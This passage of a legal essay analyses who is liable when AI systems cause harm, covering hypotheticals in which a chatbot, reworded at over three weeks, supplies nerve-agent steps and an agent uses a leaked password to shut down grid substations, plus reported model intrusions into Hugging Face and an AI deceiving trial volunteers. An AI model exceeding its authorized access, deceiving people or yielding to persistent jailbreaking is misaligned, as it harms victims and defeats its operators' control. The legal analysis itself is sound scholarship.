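On the question of access, the ruling would help Hugging Face more than hurt it. The court treats an agent as a tool, so OpenAI could not blame the model, and OpenAI had no user to blame instead. Smith's worry about turning shoppers into criminals would not arise, and breaking into a company's servers is what Congress passed the Act to prevent. The lack of intent would remain a serious obstacle, but the intent requirement comes from the statute rather than from the *Amazon* ruling.

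OpenAI's best argument from the case would be that its own computers did not contact Hugging Face directly whenever the agents went through a relay. A court should reject this argument, because hackers often route attacks through other people's computers, and that does not make the owners of those computers the hackers. Smith's reservation about companies that control their agents would allow a judge to reject it.

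The ruling would do more harm to a victim in one of van der Merwe and colleagues' scenarios, where an innocent user tells an agent to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. If the agent works through the user's browser, a judge who followed *Amazon* closely might hold that the user, not the company, entered the bank's computers. Because the user never intended to enter them, neither the user nor the company would have violated the CFAA. Companies would also have a legal reason to run their agents through customers' machines, even where this made the agents no safer. The bank could still sue the company for negligence, since Smith expressly left tort claims open, but its lawyers would have to persuade the judge not to treat "the user accessed Amazon" as a general rule about who acts.

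## One hypothetical disaster under each line of cases

A judge in a disaster case could borrow a general rule about who acts from any of these disputes. To see how much the choice of rule would matter, suppose that the same model, built by a developer worth $50 billion, is involved in two disasters.

In the attack, a man with no scientific training spends three weeks asking the developer's own chatbot how to make a nerve agent. It refuses at first, but he keeps rewording his requests, and eventually it corrects his mistakes and supplies the steps he is missing. The developer's monitoring software flags two of the conversations, but no employee reads the alerts. The man, who has $4,000 in the bank, releases the nerve agent in a railway station and kills 90 people.

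In the blackout scenario, nobody intends harm. A supermarket chain tells an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill. A small software company runs the agent on its own servers and pays the developer for access to its model. The agent finds a password left online, logs in to the regional grid operator's control system and, while trying to change the chain's tariff, shuts down six substations. The power stays off for three days in January. Sixty people die, and shops and factories lose $2 billion in sales.

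| Rule | Who acts in the attack | Who acts in the blackout | Knowledge or intent required | Do the victims reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication (*Walters*, *Starbuck*) | Undecided | Nobody publishes anything | Usually negligence, or actual malice for public figures | No, the claim protects only reputation |
| Own content (Munich, *Bouck*) | The developer, unless the man "provoked" the output | The software company or the developer | None for a German injunction, fault for damages | Only through another claim |
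| Volition (*Cablevision*) | The man | Unclear, since nobody asked for the intrusion | None | No, the rule belongs to copyright |
| Intent to help (*Cox*, *Taamneh*) | The man | There is no wrongdoer to help | Intent, or conscious and culpable participation | Hardly ever |
| Product (*Garcia*) | Nobody needs to have acted | Nobody needs to have acted | None under the strictest tests, otherwise a foreseeable risk | Yes, if the model is a defective product and the crime does not excuse its maker |
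| Agency (*Mobley*, employers' liability) | The developer, if the chatbot resembles its employee | Probably the software company | None by the employer, but the worker must have done wrong | Possibly |
| Access (*Amazon*) | Not relevant | Probably the software company | Intentional entry without authorization | No, unless somebody there intended the entry |
| Negligence | Each company answers for its own carelessness | Each company answers for its own carelessness | A risk it should have foreseen | Yes, if it was careless and this caused the deaths |

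### Which rules a court would use

Much of the disagreement in the table would never come before a judge. The families of the dead would sue under the law of physical injury, not defamation or copyright, so they would have no reason to ask who published or copied the recipe. Their lawyers would plead negligence and product liability, and neither claim requires a court to treat the model's output as the developer's act.

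The developer could raise two speech defences in the attack case, Section 230 and the First Amendment, but neither fits the blackout. The reasoning in *Bouck* would help the families against Section 230, because the chatbot itself supplied the missing steps. The families would do better to challenge the safeguards than the recipe, because Judge Conway excluded ideas and expressions from the product in *Garcia*.

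No rule in the table makes the model liable, and every rule that applies to the attack leaves the man responsible for the murders. The rules conflict on whether the developer also acted. Under the Munich approach, the developer supplied the content, so the man only triggered it. Under *Cablevision*, the output is his because he commanded it. The blackout weakens the *Cablevision* argument, because the supermarket told the software only to save money on electricity, and the software determined the rest.

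The alerts that nobody read create a more practical conflict. They would help the developer against a claim of aiding the attack, because no employee knew about the plan, but hurt it in a negligence claim, because an employee should have known. Similarly, a chatbot's many lawful uses protect its developer under *Cox* but do not excuse a missing safeguard in product liability. A judge who applied the test for aiding a wrong to a negligence claim would therefore change the result.

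Agency law looks most useful in the blackout, where there is no criminal to blame, but the court would need a standard of carelessness for software. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, doubts that a principled standard exists. A court could compare the AI agent with other agents, but it would have to choose between those built on the same model, those doing the same job and those with the same computing power, and that choice could affect whether it found the agent careless.

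### The case for negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that negligence should be the main source of liability for developers. Negligence covers harms that product liability misses because nobody sold anything, such as harms from a stolen model or from one that escapes while the developer's own staff are using it.

One of Ramakrishnan's precedents, *United States v. Stevens* (2008), resembles the attack. The Florida Supreme Court held that those who keep anthrax have a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The chatbot's developer could reply that the anthrax was stolen, whereas the chatbot gave out information that chemists can find elsewhere. That reply is weaker if the man could not have found or understood the missing steps on his own.

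The developer would probably also argue, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, that it was at least as careful as its competitors. American courts treat this as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was liable for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that sank.

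Proving causation would be harder. The families would have to show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its chatbot, led to the deaths. If the developer skipped a safety test, the families would need evidence that the test would have exposed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace causes through a model. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

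For the worst behaviour by models, Ramakrishnan would apply a malfunction doctrine. This would lift the burden of proof that defeated Walters's negligence claim. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, though the jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

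The idea extends res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without negligence. The extension would also help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, may still own shares in those companies, or need their permission to test the models.

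Courts could at first leave "malfunction" undefined, as they once did with "defect" in product liability. Ramakrishnan suggests three ways to define it later:

- the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human had done it;
- it violated a clear expectation of safety;
- it did something its developer specifically intended it not to do.

The blackout fits all three definitions, since the agent used someone else's password to enter a control system. The attack is harder to fit. A human chemist who answered a plausible student's questions would commit no crime. People do expect a chatbot to refuse to explain nerve agents, and the developer trained this one to refuse, but the attacker's success doesn't show that the model malfunctioned, just as picking a lock after three weeks doesn't show that the lock did. The doctrine would therefore help least when a determined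 criminal uses the model.

### Losses that negligence does not cover

The economic loss rule leaves some victims of careless developers without a claim, one of the gaps Ramakrishnan calls "remedial black holes". Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making intelligent-sounding predictions about share prices. Someone who loses money by relying on the bird cannot sue the trader for failing to shut its cage. Under existing doctrine, a company whose carelessly released model defrauds people is in much the same position as the trader.

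He would fill them by widening developers' duty of care to include taking reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a serious intentional tort or crime if a human did it. Developers would not be liable for every such act, because the victim would still have to prove carelessness, perhaps with the help of the malfunction doctrine.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives the proposal some support. New York's highest court let victims of a fraud sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had defrauded them, although they had lost only money. A developer is more closely connected to its model than a bank is to an employee, because the developer made the model. Ramakrishnan also notes that developers have promised governments that they will guard against dangerous behaviour, and thinks courts could hold them to those promises.

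In one of his examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company has to spend money investigating and protecting itself. Hugging Face had similar expenses. In the blackout, the wider duty could let the grid operator recover what it spent responding to the intrusion. The duty is less likely to cover the $2 billion in lost sales, because judges worry about liability to an unlimited number of people, and almost every business in the region would have a claim.

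### Liability without carelessness

A court could avoid the argument about carelessness by holding the developer strictly liable. The usual starting point is *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. American courts developed a similar rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* presents Weil's comparison of frontier AI with two standard examples of strict liability, blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals.

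The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but nonbinding summary of American law, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil thinks the second condition is clearly met for now, because few companies have the computing power to train frontier models, and expects the dispute to be about the first. Ramakrishnan expects the second to become harder to meet as more companies develop dangerous models.

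Courts also rarely apply the rule to someone who sells a dangerous thing. They hold, for instance, that selling guns is not abnormally dangerous because the danger lies in their misuse. That reasoning would protect the developer in the attack. In the blackout, the developer could say that it only supplied a tool to the software company. The victims could reply that the software company only rented access, so the model never left the developer's control. The closest parallel to *Rylands* is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which something dangerous escaped from where its owner was keeping it.

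Weil argues for strict liability because negligence depends on whether the company failed to take a precaution it should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the only precaution may be not to release it, and he thinks courts will not require that. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find that releasing the model was itself careless.

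Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would make developers withhold useful abilities. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for the theft, although it receives little of the benefit that honest students get from the same lessons. Weil would let governments subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not make the developer more willing to answer a request that might lead to a lawsuit.

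This is a good reason not to make developers pay for everything their models help people do. It is much less persuasive in the case of the attack, since hardly anyone has an honest use for the missing steps in a nerve agent recipe. A legislature could limit strict liability to a few abilities of this kind, though Ramakrishnan warns that the boundary would be hard to draw in computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill to impose strict liability on frontier developers.

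### When the developer cannot pay

The developer could pay for all the deaths in either disaster. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the interviewer says American regulators value a life at about $10 million, and Weil replies that courts tend to use somewhat lower figures. At $10 million per death, the attack comes to $900 million. The man has $4,000, so the families depend on recovering money from the developer. The developer's $50 billion would cover 5,000 deaths. Weil puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would cover 1,000.

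Beyond that point the developer is judgment-proof, and liability no longer gives it a reason to make a disaster smaller. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a company that takes enough care can avoid paying anything. He gives figures for a smaller developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The table adds the expected losses for the developer and for everyone else.

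| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Damages the developer expects to pay | Harm to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic measures would cost the developer least. Including the damages it expects to pay, they would cost $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced measures and $205 million for the comprehensive ones. The comprehensive measures would be best for society.

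Now suppose that the law requires negligence. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, so it chooses them over the basic ones. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive measures, the developer would have to spend another $190 million to avoid an expected $50 million in damages, so it goes back to the basic ones. The stricter standard therefore produces less safety than accepting the advanced measures would. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both higher levels, but his figures support this only for the advanced measures.

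Either kind of liability can also discourage a company from investigating risks. If the developer tests its chatbot and finds that it can help with nerve agents, the results show that the attack was foreseeable. If it then releases the chatbot anyway, they may support punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. A developer might even prefer to let people download the model, although this makes misuse harder to stop, because victims could then struggle to prove which model an attacker had used. The developer would not have the logs it gets when the chatbot runs on its own servers.

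Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because the public relies on developers to discover what their own models can do. Negligence law reduces the problem a little, since a company can use its tests to show that it was careful. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of their models' intrusions, so the fear of lawsuits does not always prevent disclosure, although Hugging Face had already made one of the intrusions public.

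In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. He now thinks regulators urgently need the power to make developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt. He adds that a company facing ruin over one disaster might take even greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

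Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens.

If releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. A developer with $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $5 million. The other $95 million falls on other people, and the developer has no financial reason to consider it.

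Suppose the release also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a near-miss, an accident that does $10 million of damage but could easily have been far worse. To make the developer expect to pay the missing $95 million, a court would have to award 100 times that amount, or $9.5 billion, in punitive damages whenever the near-miss occurred. The award would be 950 times the loss. If the near-miss were rarer than about 1 in 500, the award would exceed everything the developer owned, and the developer's expected payment would again be too low.

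Weil's example of a near-miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, deceives or coerces people into taking part. His follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, here $95 million. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. The last fraction is how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, divided by the average for all compensable injuries. It gives more to plaintiffs whose accidents a company could prevent only by also making a catastrophe less likely. Without it, companies might prevent the embarrassing small accidents without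 reducing the large risk.

The result depends heavily on *CT*. With a single plaintiff, the last fraction is 1. If *CT* is the compensable harm expected before the release, it is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, and the formula gives an award of $9.5 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating *CT* is a matter of working out how much harm the system has done, which would make *CT* $10 million and the award $95 million. Since the near-miss has only a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the developer would then expect to pay $950,000, or 1% of the missing amount.

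The larger award would almost certainly be unconstitutional under current law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages, on top of $1 million in compensation, against an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim over a car accident. The Court wrote that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" to a significant degree would satisfy due process. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* notes that the Court suggested an even lower limit where the compensation is substantial. At nine to one, the near-miss would produce $90 million in punitive damages, and the developer would expect to pay $900,000 of the missing $95 million.

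Another difficulty is whose harm counts. Stier explains in *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards* that each plaintiff may receive only their own share of the punishment, because other victims can sue separately. Weil's plaintiff, however, would collect mostly for harm to people the company never injured.

Weil accepts that judges would have to apply the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. He defends large awards as a deterrent because they would reflect a risk the company took. He concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that existing law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that no court has based them on a disaster that did not happen. He considers changes on both points "big asks" of judges, so he thinks legislation is more likely. A statute could meet one of the Supreme Court's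 concerns by giving defendants fair notice of how severe a penalty might be. But it could not override the constitutional limit, and notice alone would probably not make a ratio of 950 to 1 constitutional.

Weil also suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy dangerous models. This would avoid the problem of ratios and give a cautious insurer a say in the release, but only for harms that insurers are willing to cover.

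Weil's punitive damages would have to come from small cases, because after a $1 trillion disaster there would not be enough money left to collect. A judge who held in a $10 million case that only the plaintiff's own loss matters would also be deciding what a developer pays for risking a catastrophe, perhaps without anyone in the case mentioning that risk. The early AI cases have not come close to testing the idea. He admits that the scheme fails if companies do not expect near-misses to come before a catastrophe. It also fails if the victims of near-misses don't sue, and Hugging Face, which has suffered the clearest near-miss so far, has little reason to sue.

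## Statutes and model codes that could confirm or overturn the rulings

A statute can quickly settle a question that courts might otherwise argue about for decades. Congress, for example, overrode *Stratton Oakmont* within months. California and the European Union have already settled parts of the law of attribution by statute. Committees of lawyers are also writing model codes, which are not binding but which judges often follow.

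### A Canadian refund and California's Civil Code

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to civil suits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small ruling that binds no court, helped make the case for AB 316, which every court applying California law must follow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, found no defendant who had succeeded with the argument the bill bars, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. It repeated the common exaggeration that the airline had called its chatbot a separate legal entity. A letter urging the governor to sign, from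 the University of San Diego (2025), whose Children's Advocacy Institute sponsored the bill, also mentioned the ruling. The bill might well have passed without *Moffatt*, since its supporters were mostly worried about harm to children, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

The statute does not determine liability. A plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and a defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of "any other person or entity". Legislators added these provisions after TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) calls the measure "largely preemptive", because AI companies had been relying on other defences, such as the First Amendment and Section 230, which the statute does not affect.

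The reservation about foreseeability could still allow much of the banned argument. In the blackout, the software company could not argue that the agent shut down the substations by itself, but it could argue that nobody would have expected an agent looking for a cheaper tariff to log in to a grid operator's control system. A judge would then have to decide whether this was a point about foreseeability or the banned defence reworded.

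AB 316 hardly matters in the attack, because the developer would blame the man, not the chatbot. The statute may have more effect on juries. An AI system is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so a California jury could not assign it a share of the fault, though many of the mock jurors wanted to.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes much further. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it defines software as a product. Software includes AI systems that people use over the internet, according to the preamble (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail under the directive.

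The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software, so a disaster in 2027 could easily involve a model the new rules don't cover. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, and an update can be a substantial modification.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, so disclaimers like those that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would offer little protection. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour, so Europe also has a rule against the defence that AB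 316 bans.

The directive also helps victims with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose what it has. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to keep logs;
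- it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use;
- proof would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last presumption can also apply to causation. To rely on it, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works, according to the preamble. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, but they are close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants American judges to develop, and Europe's legislators have enacted them.

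A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the harm. The preamble gives the example of a person exploiting a security flaw. The victims' families could argue that the man's three weeks of rewording his requests were similar, but they would first have to show that the chatbot was defective. The preamble counts misuse as foreseeable only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives children's behaviour as an example. The developer would reply that no one is entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand a determined murderer.

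It could also argue that the recipe was not a product, since the preamble excludes information. The EU's Court of Justice made the same distinction in 2021, in a case as minor as the American one about mushrooms. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will now have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a defect in the software or, like the newspaper's advice, only information.

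The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss, property used only for work, and all claims by companies for their own losses. If the blackout happened in Europe, the families of the 60 dead could claim under the directive, but the shops and factories could not use it to recover any of their $2 billion in losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about a bank customer whose AI agent loses money. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is a company, and OpenAI could also argue that it had never put its research model on the market.

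A second directive, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps by making negligence claims easier. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and withdrew it that October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have contributed, since the US vice president had just criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris.

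The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the case for a new law with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, and notes that recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have made the question more urgent. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over it.

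Even the directive that passed depends on national parliaments. In general, a victim cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company until the member state has put it into national law. Five days before the December 9, 2026 deadline for doing so, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

### What the frontier laws offer a plaintiff

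California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with harm on the scale of the two disasters, but neither makes a developer compensate the victims. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

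The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described the pending bill, which then provided for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor's agreement with legislators reduced these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and dropped a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest either law came to a duty of care towards the public.

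A breach of these laws could still help a plaintiff who sues for negligence. California's Evidence Code lets a court presume carelessness if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. The presumption can apply even if the statute gives no one a right to sue.

Suppose the developer in the attack had promised in its framework that staff would review every alert about chemical weapons. Nobody read the two alerts about the man, so the families could argue that the developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. They would gain much less from a missed deadline for filing a report, because missing it did not cause any deaths. But developers write their own frameworks. A company that promises little is less likely to violate its framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to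 keep the promises vague.

Published frameworks may be more useful as evidence of what other companies do. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, calls both laws disclosure statutes in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a spring 2026 interview in Consumer Finance Monitor. He hopes courts will build the disclosed best practices into the standard of care, so that developers compete to be safer. A plaintiff could then compare the defendant's framework with those of its competitors, the kind of evidence Walters lacked.

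### Bills that pull in opposite directions

Congress could override all the state laws, including state court rulings. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A December 2025 executive order then directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot itself repeal a state's tort law.

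In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, among other things, to bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress enacted that wording, courts would have to decide whether a negligence award counts as a penalty. If they decided that it does, the families' case over the attack would end, whatever the early rulings had established. Alan Kaplinsky, the lawyer who interviewed Geistfeld, could think of no specific federal law on AI at the time and had no idea when one might come. Illinois passed its frontier law a few months later despite the threat of pre-emption.

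Florida's attorney general wants nearly the opposite of what the White House recommended. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports a proposal for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". The attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating the Florida State University shooting, so this rule, too, has one vivid case behind it. Such a law could spare victims much of the argument over superseding cause. But its effect would depend on what "participate" means, because a chatbot would give a gunman and a visiting parent the same answer about when a campus is busy.

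A Rhode Island bill, which AI Frontiers described in 2025, would have made developers liable to people who were not using the model if the model's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. Where a claim required a state of mind, the court would have presumed that the AI had it unless the developer proved otherwise. Under such a rule, the victim of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would not need to show that an employee intended it.

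Other legislators have tried to limit liability. California's SB 813 proposed a presumption against liability for developers whose models had a certificate from an approved private body. The bill would have rewarded precautions taken before a disaster, but a lax certifier could have protected the developer of a dangerous model.

### Codes that bind nobody

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes the Restatements. Section 402A of a 1960s Restatement did much to spread strict product liability through American courts. Geistfeld recalls that the section took up about 14 pages, and that by the 1990s the ALI needed more than 300 to restate the law that had grown from it.

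In October 2024 the ALI approved a project on civil liability for AI, with Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as the reporters, who write the drafts. It will produce Principles instead of a Restatement because there are too few cases to restate. The reporters work out answers by applying existing tort law to AI. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade, but expects courts to cite preliminary drafts. In spring 2026 he and Ramakrishnan were finishing the first set of materials for a June meeting with their advisers. The ALI's council and members must approve the text before it becomes the institute's official position.

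The American Law Institute's project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, could reinforce some early rulings and undo others. It covers only bodily injury and property damage, and leaves copyright, defamation and privacy to separate projects. This makes courts less likely to apply a rule about song lyrics in a case about a nerve agent.

Geistfeld is also unhappy with the distinction that judges drew in the social media cases, and Judge Conway drew in *Garcia*, between a product's design and the information it delivers. Everything a language model produces is information, so if information is always a service, hardly anything is left for product liability to cover. He thinks the law treats tangible goods as products because the maker's safety decisions are built into them, so a court can judge the product itself without examining the maker's conduct. The reporters have been looking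 for a test that classifies some information as a product on that basis. Their advisers were lukewarm about the first version, and the reporters rewrote it.

The draft assigns duties by layer, according to what each company can control. For example, only the company that trains a model can choose its training data, while the company that offers it to the public may be the only one that can monitor its use. In the nurse example, this would divide responsibility between the developer and the screening company according to what each could have prevented. The reporters have left the liability of users for later, whereas American copyright law started with the customer's liability.

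Geistfeld thinks it is foreseeable that somebody will ask a model how to build a bioweapon, and that developers should therefore install filters. If the Principles adopt this view, a judge in the attack case would have a respectable source for rejecting the argument that the man's crime was unforeseeable.

The American Law Institute lists lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the project's participants, and Geistfeld developed the original proposal with people in the industry. Companies that litigate often can thus argue for a rule without waiting for a suitable case. But the list also includes plaintiffs' lawyers, critics of the industry and several judges, among them Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over the California trial on social media addiction. Geistfeld points out that a one-sided text would carry less weight in court.

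England has a similar body, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose legal statements explain how existing law probably applies to new technology. Judges take these statements seriously. In December 2019, about a month after the taskforce published its reasoning that bitcoin is property, the High Court adopted it. The taskforce has since drafted a statement on AI and took comments on it until February 13, 2026.

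According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the draft takes the position that an AI system has no legal personality. It concludes that a company cannot be vicariously liable for what the system does, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person. An English judge who agreed would reject Lior's proposal to treat AI systems like employees. The draft also expresses doubt that English product liability law covers software on its own, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that law.

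The families in the attack would be troubled most by the draft's view that a developer is "very unlikely" to be responsible for someone else's deliberate misuse. The draft allows a narrow exception for a company that creates a source of danger, for instance by building a model without suitable safeguards when it knows what harm the model could do, but expects such cases to be rare. This is a defensible reading of English precedent, which rarely holds anyone liable for a stranger's crime. However, most of that precedent concerns offenders such as burglars and vandals rather than products that can teach their users chemistry.

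The draft also cites *Moffatt*, in which a Canadian tribunal (the draft calls it a court) held an airline liable for its chatbot. It says more analysis is needed to know whether an English court would agree. According to the draft, a company is more likely to be liable for a chatbot that it presents as its authorised representative.

### Nuclear power and oil

Congress has replaced court-made liability for catastrophes, sometimes before one happened and sometimes after. In 1957, before any commercial reactor had had a serious accident, it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. Insurers would cover only about $60 million for each reactor, and companies refused to risk liability beyond that. The Price-Anderson Act required companies to buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million of public money on top, and capped liability for one accident at the total of $560 million.

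Until 1966, state courts decided who was liable for a reactor accident. Congress then made reactor operators give up most of their defences after a sufficiently serious accident, so they could no longer argue that they had been careful or that someone else's unforeseeable act was to blame. Congress later moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry, and the operators' insurance and shared fund now total about $16 billion.

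A similar law for AI disasters would spare victims the argument over superseding cause and guarantee that there was money to collect. But $16 billion would cover only 8% of the losses from an accident that did $200 billion of damage, and anything more would depend on Congress. Under the nuclear law, operators also kept their defences after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because the regulator decided that the accident had not been serious enough to remove them.

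The Oil Pollution Act followed a disaster. Congress had argued about oil spills for some fifteen years without agreeing on a general law. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Act in August 1990 with no votes against the final text.

The Act settles attribution by naming a "responsible party", generally the owner or operator of the ship or facility, who must pay for a spill even without having been careless. The owner is not liable if an unconnected third party was solely at fault and the owner took due care. The Act also lets people recover lost income even if the oil damaged none of their own property. Courts applying maritime law had mostly rejected such claims since a 1927 Supreme Court ruling about a damaged propeller. A comparable AI statute would let the shops in the blackout claim for their lost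 sales.

The Act was not retroactive, so it did not help the Alaskans whose losses had prompted it. They sued under the older law, and a jury awarded them $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court cut this to about $500 million in 2008, nineteen years after the spill. The Act's liability limits were also too low by the time the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in 2010. Damages for an offshore spill were capped at $75 million unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and its total costs passed $60 billion.

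Legislatures do correct liability law, but not reliably. Congress acted quickly when an industry asked for help, in 1957 and after *Stratton Oakmont*, and when an oil spill drew national attention. But it has left *Zeran* largely alone for almost thirty years. California legislators voted almost unanimously for AB 316, which rejects an argument that had never won a case. European governments could not agree on the AI Liability Directive, which would have changed the outcome of lawsuits.

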